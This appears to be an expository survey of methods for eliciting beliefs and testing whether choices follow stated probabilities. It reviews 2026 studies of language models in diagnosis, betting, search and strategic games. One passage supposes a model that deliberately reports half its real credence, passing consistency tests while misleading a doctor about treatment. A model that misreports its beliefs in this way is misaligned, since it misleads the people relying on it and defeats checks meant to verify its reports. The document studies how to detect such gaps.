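Payments meant to make people report honestly can also distort their reports. Nyarko and Schotter's rule paid 10 cents, minus 10 cents times the square of the probability the student gave to the wrong colour. A student who reported 80% for one colour would get 9.6 cents if she was right and 3.6 cents if she was wrong, but reporting 50% guaranteed 7.5 cents. A cautious student might prefer the guarantee, though few of the students seem to have done so. Wolff and Folli used a *binarized scoring rule*, under which a less accurate report reduces the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because a person either wins the prize or doesn't, even a cautious one should maximise her chance of winning.

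That still isn't enough if the value of the prize depends on the event she is predicting. Suppose a supporter of a political party has a credence of 0.5 that it will win an election, and would enjoy the prize twice as much if it did. Her best report under the binarized rule is 67%. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows how to detect this with one more question, which offers her a choice between two coin tosses:

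- The first gives her both the prize and a small donation to her party's campaign, or neither.
- The second gives her either the prize or the donation, but not both.

Both tosses offer an even chance of the prize and an even chance of the donation, so they differ only in whether the two come together. If the donation would raise her credence in victory to 0.51, the prize is worth 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 1 = 1.51 with the donation and 1.50 without it. She therefore prefers the first toss, which shows that she overstated her credence, whereas preferring the second would show that she understated it. Her choice shows the direction of the error but not its size.

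Hedging is a separate problem, which arises when an experimenter pays for both the prediction and the choice. A student who picks green in Nyarko and Schotter's game earns less if her opponent picks red. She can insure against this by overstating the probability of red, which earns her more for her prediction if her opponent does pick red. Nyarko and Schotter limited the temptation by paying at most $6 in total for predictions, compared with average winnings of $15 from the game. Wolff and Folli paid for a choice from one round and a prediction from another, so participants could not use one to insure against a loss on the other.

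Asking for a belief may also change the choice that follows. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that asking changed how people played a repeated game, though only for the player whose possible payoffs were very unequal. It also made the choices fit models of belief learning better, so asking can strengthen the link between belief and choice that it is meant to measure. Nyarko and Schotter ran their game again without asking for beliefs and concluded that people played in much the same way. But one of their two joint statistical tests gave a p-value of 0.0145, which is evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level.

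People may choose first and then state a belief that justifies the choice. Nyarko and Schotter considered whether students really relied on how often their opponent had picked each colour. If so, the choices should have been best responses to those frequencies as well as to the stated beliefs, but many weren't. This is evidence against that hidden rule, but students could have used others.

### Choice with noise

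A best-response test also requires the observer to know what the agent wants. It is reasonable to guess that students in an experiment want money, but there is no comparable guess for a language model. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised tests that don't require knowing what the model wants. They describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability of a disease, then give the same description in a separate conversation and ask for a diagnosis. Neither answer can influence the other, which is hard to ensure with people.

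The tests allow for an agent that doesn't always choose the best act. A *perturbed utility maximiser* picks a probability qₐ for each act a, so as to maximise

Σₐ qₐ · EU(a) − C(q)

and then chooses an act at random with those probabilities. The first term is the expected utility of choosing in this way. C is a cost that depends on the choice probabilities themselves. It must be strictly convex, which means that averaging two sets of probabilities always costs less than the average of their two costs.

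The standard example is *softmax* choice, where C(q) = Σₐ qₐ log qₐ. This cost is lowest when all acts are equally likely, so it discourages the agent from committing itself to one. The best choice probabilities are then

qₐ = exp(EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(EU(b))

The doctor loses 1 by treating an uninfected patient and 10 by failing to treat an infected one. If she follows this rule, she will treat 39% of the time when her credence in infection is 5%, half the time at her threshold of 1/11, and 91% of the time at 30%. She makes most of her mistakes near the threshold, where they add least to her expected loss.

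Nyarko and Schotter fitted a rule of this kind to their students' choices. The average log-likelihood per choice was −0.615 using stated beliefs, compared with about −0.684 using beliefs calculated from past moves and −0.693 for a coin toss. Stated beliefs therefore contained most of the useful information, but the fitted rule was noisy enough that a first player who was certain her opponent would pick green would still have picked red about one time in six.

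Other cost functions describe other agents. One describes an agent that balances expected utility against departures from a default policy, much as developers train language models to earn rewards without straying too far from an earlier version. The definition's main restriction is that utility may depend on the act and the state but not on the evidence. Without that restriction, an observer could explain any diagnosis by assigning high utility to giving it to patients of that description, regardless of the model's beliefs.

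### Information missing from the stated belief

The first test follows from the definition in three steps:

1. The evidence about a patient affects expected utilities only through the agent's credence that the patient is ill. Two patients with the same credence therefore have the same chance of each diagnosis.
2. Among patients with credence p, this chance is the same for those who are in fact ill and those who aren't, because the agent can't see who is ill.
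3. Once an observer knows the credence, the diagnosis therefore gives him no further information about whether the patient is ill.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of heart disease, and then diagnoses it in 40 of them:

| | Ill | Healthy | Proportion ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed (40) | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Not diagnosed (60) | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| All (100) | 30 | 70 | 30% |

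The 30% is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But if the diagnoses were based on that credence, about 12 of the 40 diagnosed patients and 18 of the other 60 would be ill. The model must have used evidence about these patients that its stated probability did not reflect. Predicting 30% for everybody gives a mean squared error of 0.21, while predicting 50% for the diagnosed patients and 17% for the others gives 0.183, which is 13% lower.

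No utility function can explain this pattern. An agent that strongly wanted to avoid missing a case might diagnose 90 of the 100 patients, and one that strongly wanted to avoid false alarms might diagnose 5, but neither preference would help it identify which patients are ill. Yamin and colleagues show that the same holds for agents that distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, as in prospect theory. The test requires only that the credence alone determines the choice probabilities.

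### Choices that move with the stated belief

An agent could pass the first test by stating random numbers and choosing at random, so the second test checks whether choices change with the stated belief. Let q be the choice probabilities at credence p, and q′ those at a higher credence p′. The agent prefers q to q′ at p, and q′ to q at p′. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs C(q) and C(q′) and leaves a condition on utilities. When the patient is either ill or healthy, it reduces to

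Σₐ qₐ · dₐ ≤ Σₐ q′ₐ · dₐ

where dₐ is the utility of act a if the patient is ill, minus its utility if the patient is healthy. As the credence in illness rises, choices must shift towards acts that are relatively better for ill patients.

With only two acts, this means that the probability of one of them must never fall as the credence rises. A third act makes it less simple, as in this invented example where the model can also defer:

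| Stated probability | Diagnose as ill | Defer | Diagnose as healthy | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.875 |

Deferral becomes more common and then less common, which is reasonable because deferring suits doubtful cases. The last column gives the average of d, where d is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0 for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring. This average rises at each step, so the choices pass the test.

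The observer doesn't know the real values of d, so he searches for any values between 0 and 1 that make the average rise throughout. A linear program finds the values that make the smallest rise as large as possible, and that rise is the test's margin. A positive margin means that choices move strictly with the belief, and a negative one means that no utility function could explain them. In the example, setting d for deferral to about 0.55 gives the largest margin, 0.31.

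Because the test allows every utility function, some strange behaviour passes. A model that diagnosed illness *less* often as its stated probability of illness rose would pass, because a utility function that rewards wrong diagnoses would explain its choices. A margin of zero is even weaker evidence. An agent that diagnosed illness in 40% of patients at random would meet the weak form of the condition, because its choice probabilities would stay the same whatever the probability of illness.

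### What passing both tests proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests are jointly sufficient as well as necessary. If a set of stated beliefs, choices and outcomes passes both, some perturbed utility maximiser that really holds the stated beliefs would produce the same data. (The cost function in this result need only be convex, not strictly convex.) Passing the second test guarantees that some utility function and cost function together generate the choice probabilities. Passing the first ensures that an agent choosing with those probabilities would be right and wrong about the same numbers of patients as the model was. An observer with only these data and no assumptions about the model's utilities therefore has no further test to apply.

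Like a representation theorem, this proves only that the agent behaves *as if* it held certain beliefs. Suppose a model always states half its real credence. It passes both tests, because it still states the same probability for patients about whom it has the same credence, and a higher probability when its credence is higher. Yet it could badly mislead a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 1/11. She would read a stated 5% as a reason not to treat, when the model's real credence was 10%, which is above the threshold. A best-response test could expose the discrepancy, but only if the observer knew the model's utilities. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting or deception by a sophisticated agent.

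### Results for four language models

Yamin and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used real medical and survey data, and the others used probability models built by a pediatrician. Each task had 200 cases, and each model answered every case five times, with the option to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

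All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because the choices contained information about the outcome that the stated probability didn't. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the choice. Averages over the four tasks were:

| | Reduction in squared error from adding the choice | Average margin on the second test |
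|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

For every model but Llama, the average reduction was less than half of the 13% in the example with 100 patients. Adding the choice clearly improved the predictions in only 8 of the 16 combinations. But the reduction varied widely between tasks. For heart disease, it was 10% even for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that does well on one task may therefore give misleading probabilities on another.

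Imprecise reporting, rather than withholding, may explain some of the missing information. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, similar to that of the people Wolff and Folli asked twice. Suppose that patients with a stated probability of 30% really have a range of calibrated credences with that standard deviation. Knowing each credence exactly would then reduce the squared error of 0.21 by 0.1² = 0.01, or about 5%. Imprecision on this scale could account for much of the average reduction for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, although a diagnosis would reveal only part of the exact credence. It is too small to explain the reductions of about 30% for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease and Llama on diabetes.

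All 16 combinations still failed after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities, replacing each with a figure that better matched the observed frequencies. In the example, the 100 patients would all keep the same 30%, because correcting a number can't separate patients who share it. Recalibration can also discard information by merging nearby probabilities into one. The estimated dependence between choices and outcomes rose in 15 of the 16 combinations.

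The models did better on the second test. Choices moved strictly with the stated probability in 9 combinations and were consistent with weak movement in 6, including all four for diabetes. Only Llama's choices about fever violated the condition, by a margin of −0.011. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may have given nearly all the diabetes patients the same diagnosis, since adding its choice didn't improve the predictions at all. If so, its choices varied too little for the test to measure much.

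A credence that guides action should also stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities again, telling the models that squared error would determine their score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed by about as much as they did when the question was repeated. Llama's typically changed by 22 percentage points, more than twice its variation when the question was repeated. Anyone explaining one of Llama's diagnoses would first have to decide which of its two probabilities to use.

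The last check was for coherence. A model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities of illness given each possible value of some further fact, such as the patient's age group, weighted by the probability it gives each value. All the models were typically much less coherent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the tests of choice weren't reliably more coherent. An agent can act consistently on a probability that doesn't fit its other probabilities, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

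## How language models act on their stated probabilities

Three larger studies have compared the probabilities that language models state with the choices the models make, and the studies reached conflicting conclusions. Pal and colleagues concluded that models frequently act against their own confidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single degree of belief predicts most of what highly capable models do. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that small models often contradict a probability they have given in the same reply, and that training corrects much of this. No model appears in more than one of the three studies.

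### Bets against a market

Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models with published weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. In the first test, a market priced heads on a fair coin at 0.25 or 0.75, and each model had $100 to bet. A model whose utility is proportional to money should stake everything on the underpriced side. If its utility is logarithmic, it should use the Kelly criterion and stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money, where p is its credence in the underpriced side and m is that side's price. Here the fraction is a third. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma chose the wrong side at any point.

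The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. In one conversation, the experimenters asked a model for the probability of an event without showing it any odds. In another, they showed it the market's odds and asked it to bet. The model should have bet on Yes if its probability was above the market price and on No if it was below. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its probability supported. Several strong models, including those in the GPT series, bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

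The coin toss shows that the stronger models could bet in line with an agreed probability. They went wrong only when they had to supply the probability themselves.

### Whether the odds changed the belief

Unlike the belief question, the betting prompt showed the odds, warned that the market might be wrong, and asked the model to form its own estimate before betting. But Pal and colleagues compared the bet with the earlier probability, not the new estimate. Each Metaculus question had at least 100 forecasters, so their combined opinion is good evidence, and a sensible agent would revise its probability on seeing it.

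Deferring to the market can't by itself reverse a bet, though. One question asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market priced Yes at 0.454. Suppose a model had earlier given Yes a probability of 60%. By the Kelly criterion, it should stake $26.70 on Yes. If the model moves its estimate halfway to the price after seeing the odds, to 52.7%, it should stake $13.40, still on Yes. It should switch to No only if its estimate falls below the price.

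Deference combined with random variation could produce some reversals. If a model's estimate when it bets has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimate will be above the price 93% of the time without deference, 77% of the time if the odds have moved it halfway to the price, and 56% of the time if they have moved it nine tenths of the way. But a model whose estimates varied this much so close to the price would also bet inconsistently from one occasion to the next, whereas each model's betting directions under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 90%. This kind of variation also cannot explain why some models bet on the opposite side most of the time.

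A systematic influence is more likely, and the prompt's worked example may be one. It uses the question's own price of 0.454 and an assumed true probability of 0.554, and the recommended bet is $18.30 on Yes. A model whose estimate moved towards 0.554 would favour Yes regardless of the probability it had stated earlier. Irrelevant numbers did change forecasts in the Dutch-book study of stock returns, but Pal and colleagues didn't report results for a prompt without the example, so this remains a guess.

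The way belief was measured could also explain some reversals. Pal and colleagues took one set of probabilities from the tokens T and F, and these token probabilities can differ widely from a model's credence. For example, a model with a credence of 30% should bet on Yes at a price of 20%, but if it gives T a probability of only 2%, the token probability supports No. This doesn't explain the mismatches with probabilities that the models stated in words.

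### Searching and standing firm

The other two experiments involved no market odds. In one, the models answered 400 trivia questions and gave their confidence in each answer. In a separate conversation, they could call a search tool instead of answering. The prompt said that the tool was reliable and that they should use it only if unsure.

"Unsure" doesn't specify a decision threshold, so Pal and colleagues checked only whether the models searched less as their confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation between confidence and the rate of answering without a search. A score of +1 means the rate rose from each group to the next. Most scores were positive but moderate. Mistral's score was close to zero when it stated its confidence in words, as was Llama's when the confidence came from token probabilities.

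In the last experiment, the experimenters told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. With confidence measured by token probabilities, the average consistency score over four sets of questions was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as for Mistral. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17.

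These scores ignore the size of the differences between groups. A model that kept between 97% and 99% of its answers in every group could score anywhere from −1 to +1, though its behaviour would hardly vary. A low score therefore means the order of the groups was wrong, which may not matter in practice.

Pal and colleagues found that the three smaller models became more consistent when told to end each answer with a percentage confidence. This instruction raised their average score by 0.19 when confidence was measured by sampling repeated answers. An explicit instruction to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others raised it by 0.12. The stated percentage may directly influence how a model responds to a challenge, since it is already in the conversation. However, asking for a percentage raised the score based on token probabilities by only 0.01.

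### Consistent choices from bad beliefs

Among the seven models tested, the better calibrated ones weren't reliably more consistent. Across the experiments, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task performance and consistency. These figures don't establish that calibration and consistency are unrelated in general, because with seven models a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

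A model can act in line with its stated probabilities even when they are inaccurate. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested models on a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had considered at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one of those pieces was royal.

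Capturing a piece that is probably royal is an excellent move, so these choices fitted the stated beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong. The same kind of capture succeeded in 2 of 14 attempts for GPT-5 mini and 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts with a small token budget and 4 of 10 with a larger one. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear. The task may also have been nearly impossible, since no method that Joshi tried reliably did better than giving every piece an equal probability once secret transfers were possible. Even so, a model shouldn't be confident about which piece is royal if it can't tell.

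Joshi also reports that in 74% of the 91 captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two candidate squares, the piece it took was on a square it had not listed. He treats this as evidence of a belief-action gap, but chess players capture pieces for many reasons. In one game, the model took a piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won because the piece turned out to be royal, though it had given that square no probability. Capturing on an unlisted square contradicts the model's belief only if that belief made another move better, which the experiment didn't measure.

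### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each reply from the model was a noisy sign of an underlying degree of belief, z, and asked how well z could predict the model's other replies.

The study tested nine models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result, with 500 cases in each domain.

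Each model gave 16 outputs for every case, each in response to a separate prompt. Three were reports of its belief: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four thresholds in three different ways. At a threshold of 10%, for example, the prompts were:

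- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

For each decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve relating z to the chance that the model would act:

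log-odds of acting = β · (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Here t is the belief at which the model acts half the time, and β > 0 measures how sharply its behaviour changes around t. With t = 0.2 and β = 2, a model would act 4% of the time at a belief of 5%, half the time at 20%, and 94% of the time at 50%. Requiring the stated probability to equal z on average fixed the scale of z. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on about 80% of the cases, then predicted decisions from reports, and reports from decisions, in the rest.

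The measure of success was *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model gave different answers to a prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for the weakest. Allowing two underlying numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the other answers' predictive performance above chance. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, because chance is 0.50.

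A model can have high concordance and still make systematically wrong decisions, because Smolin and Wilder fitted the threshold t separately for each prompt. Suppose a model should accept a bet whenever its credence is above 10%, but accepts only above 30%. It makes the wrong decision about every patient in between, even though its choices are perfectly consistent with a 30% threshold. Smolin and Wilder also compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and many accepted bets only at a higher probability than instructed. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they present in detail.

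This result is relevant to the bets in Pal and colleagues' study because a model that requires extra confidence before betting will sometimes bet against its stated probability, or refuse a bet that the probability supports, even if all its choices depend on the same belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the condition that a decision should add no information about the outcome beyond what the belief contains. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the outcome's frequency. However, they inferred the belief from all 16 outputs, including the decision being tested, which makes the test easier to pass than one based on a single stated probability.

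### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning

A model's stated probabilities and its decisions can agree across cases without having a common cause inside the model. For example, two unconnected procedures for reading medical records could both correctly rank a 70-year-old with diabetes as at higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old. A stronger test keeps the case fixed and checks whether the model's stated probability and its decisions vary together.

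Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each case without committing to a number, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 answers from each model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variance within a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. If the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reasoning and the remaining randomness would each contribute a standard deviation of about 7 points.

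In a related test, the researchers asked for all 16 outputs after each piece of reasoning. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. The facts about the patient were identical in every case, so the improvement must have come from something in the reasoning that affected both kinds of reply.

A test that measures a model's belief in one conversation and its choice in another will therefore exaggerate the gap between them. The two replies may follow different reasoning, much as the people in Wolff and Folli's experiment seemed to use different probabilities seven seconds apart. Even so, evidence from one line of reasoning about a case usually predicted, to some extent, the model's replies after different reasoning about the same case. The belief seems to depend partly on the model and the facts, and partly on what the model has just written.

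Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found further signs that written reasoning guides action. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a text map, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning and forced a choice to see which move was most likely at that point. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The most likely move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the inserted text, but editing the model's activations had only a limited effect.

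Okcu and colleagues also used probes to estimate the agent's belief about its situation, and inferred its values from its moves. They then calculated how much value the agent lost by not choosing the best move given that belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the estimated belief became less precise. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves. But in three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway.

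### Shifted beliefs and misapplied payoffs

A wrong decision can come from a belief that changed when the payoffs appeared, or from a failure to apply the payoffs. To separate these two causes, Yamin and colleagues tested six small models (Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B, and Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B) on 200 cases from 20 domains, including loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures.

For each case, the researchers asked a model five times for a probability, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. They then presented the same facts in a new conversation with a choice and its payoffs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. For example, a model might first give a student a 30% chance of dropping out. If unnecessary support means a loss of 100 and failing to support a student who drops out means a loss of 1,000, the model should offer support when the probability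 is above about 9%. If the model now gives 5% and withholds support, its decision fits its new probability, but the probability has shifted. If it still gives 30% and withholds support, it has misapplied the payoffs. The decision alone would not distinguish these two cases.

Some of the apparent shift is sampling noise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a new answer will differ from the mean of five earlier ones by about 9 points on average, even when nothing has changed. Yamin and colleagues measured this noise for each model and removed it from the shifts.

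The researchers varied the costs to give thresholds of about 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%, and presented every decision in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or choosing between a fixed fee and a conditional one. With two repetitions, this came to 16,000 prompts for each prompting style. When the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so the worst models were barely using the payoffs. The models' probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond the sampling noise.

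Asking for reasoning reduced the share of decisions in which Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B misapplied the payoffs to between 5% and 8%. The three smaller models still made errors in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with a worked example. Models may therefore misapply payoffs largely because they have trouble with the calculation, which the larger models could do when they were able to write it out.

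The shifts in probability are harder to interpret. Yamin and colleagues set the payoffs independently of the facts of the case, and an agent who knew this would ignore them when estimating the probability. But the prompts didn't tell the models this, so some of the shift in the insurance, betting and trading versions could be a reasonable inference from what looked like a price.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports that models failed to use relevant information they had. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly played a two-option game against an opponent that chose at random with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained probes to estimate those probabilities from the models' activations. Choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

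A probe trained on the opponent's real behaviour finds the most accurate information it can, which may not be the belief that guides the model. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations in the direction the probe had found, the models' choices moved towards the expected ones in only about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. But the models would also have done better if they had chosen the best responses to the beliefs they stated in words. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices more than leaving them implicit, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. A good belief is therefore not enough if a model doesn't combine it properly with the payoffs. The models had no room to do this in writing because they had to answer with a single letter. Yamin and colleagues' direct prompts also left no room for it.

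### Training models to follow their own probabilities

Yamin and colleagues next trained the six models to make decisions that fit their own beliefs. For each case, they averaged the probabilities the model had given before seeing any payoffs, then trained it to respond with that average and the decision that had the highest expected utility at that probability. One version of the training used only these short answers. The other also included the model's own reasoning about the evidence and a calculation with the payoffs. Neither used the real outcomes, so the aim was consistency rather than accuracy.

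To check whether the models had learned a general procedure, Yamin and colleagues kept five of the 20 domains out of the training data. They also trained separate versions of each model without particular ways of presenting the payoffs, sometimes leaving out entire families of presentation, such as both bets and trades.

Training on short answers made every model misapply payoffs less often, in both new and familiar domains. The error rate in new domains was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones for all models but one, which made fewer errors in new domains. The models had much more difficulty with unfamiliar payoffs, and when a whole family of presentations was new, between 16% and 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

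Training with reasoning worked better overall. For Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, it cut misapplied payoffs to below 2% on familiar presentations. But on unfamiliar payoff families, Gemma 4 E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse after this training than they had with reasoning before it. They seem to have learned the calculation for the kinds of payoff they had practised and become somewhat worse at handling others.

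Training on short answers reduced the excess shift in the models' stated probabilities to between 2 and 12 percentage points. Unfamiliar presentations added at most 2 points, but unfamiliar domains doubled or tripled the shift. How well a model kept to its probability therefore depended more on the subject, while its use of the payoffs depended mostly on how the prompt described them. This is a good reason to treat the two failures separately, since improving one may not improve the other.

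### Recognising that a cost is missing

A probability doesn't determine a decision unless the costs of errors are specified. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the prompts and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the dropout example, the prompt might include the cost of missing a student who drops out (1,000) and the irrelevant fact that support takes about 45 minutes, but omit the cost of unnecessary support. The model should then give its probability, identify the missing cost and make no decision.

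Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified what information was missing, or that none was, in only 11% to 43% of prompts. A model that always replied that it had enough information would have been right half the time. After training on short answers, accuracy was 85% for Gemma 4 E2B and at least 93% for the other five. But the same models misapplied the payoffs in 12% to 27% of the prompts where nothing was missing.

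Yamin and colleagues got better results by dividing the task between two trained versions of each model. The first checked whether any cost was missing and passed the complete problems to the second, which had been trained to reason through decisions. For five of the six models, this gave the highest overall accuracy, between 88% and 99%. But the second version calculates its own probability without seeing the one the first reported, so anyone explaining a decision should use the second version's probability.

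### Why the conclusions differ

The studies compared choices with different kinds of belief and applied different standards:

| | Pal and colleagues (bets) | Smolin and Wilder | Yamin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | A separate conversation | The model's other replies | The same reply as the choice |
| New evidence with the choice | The market's odds | None | None, though some payoffs resemble prices |
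| Reasoning before the choice | Allowed | Requested | Forbidden or requested |
| A stable but wrong threshold | Counts as inconsistent | Doesn't lower concordance | Counts as inconsistent |

How consistent a model's choices appear also depends on how far its probabilities are from the threshold. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the threshold was the market price, a crowd forecast that is often close to a well-informed forecaster's estimate, so many of the bets may have been close calls. Smolin and Wilder used the same few thresholds for every case, whether the risk was high or low. Suppose again that a model's probability varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its choice will match the one its average probability implies 69% of the time if that average is 5 points from the threshold, and 98% of the time if it is 20 points away. The same model could therefore appear unreliable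 in one experiment and almost perfectly consistent in the other.

The studies also tested different models, and in both of the newer studies the stronger models were generally more consistent, at least when they could reason first. GPT-5.6 Terra may really be more consistent than GPT-4o, but Smolin and Wilder didn't test it on the bets that Pal and colleagues used, and their main measure would not have counted some of the errors that Pal and colleagues did. Yamin and colleagues' method could settle part of the question. Asking the model for a new probability alongside each Metaculus bet would show whether the odds had changed its belief or it had bet against a belief it still held.
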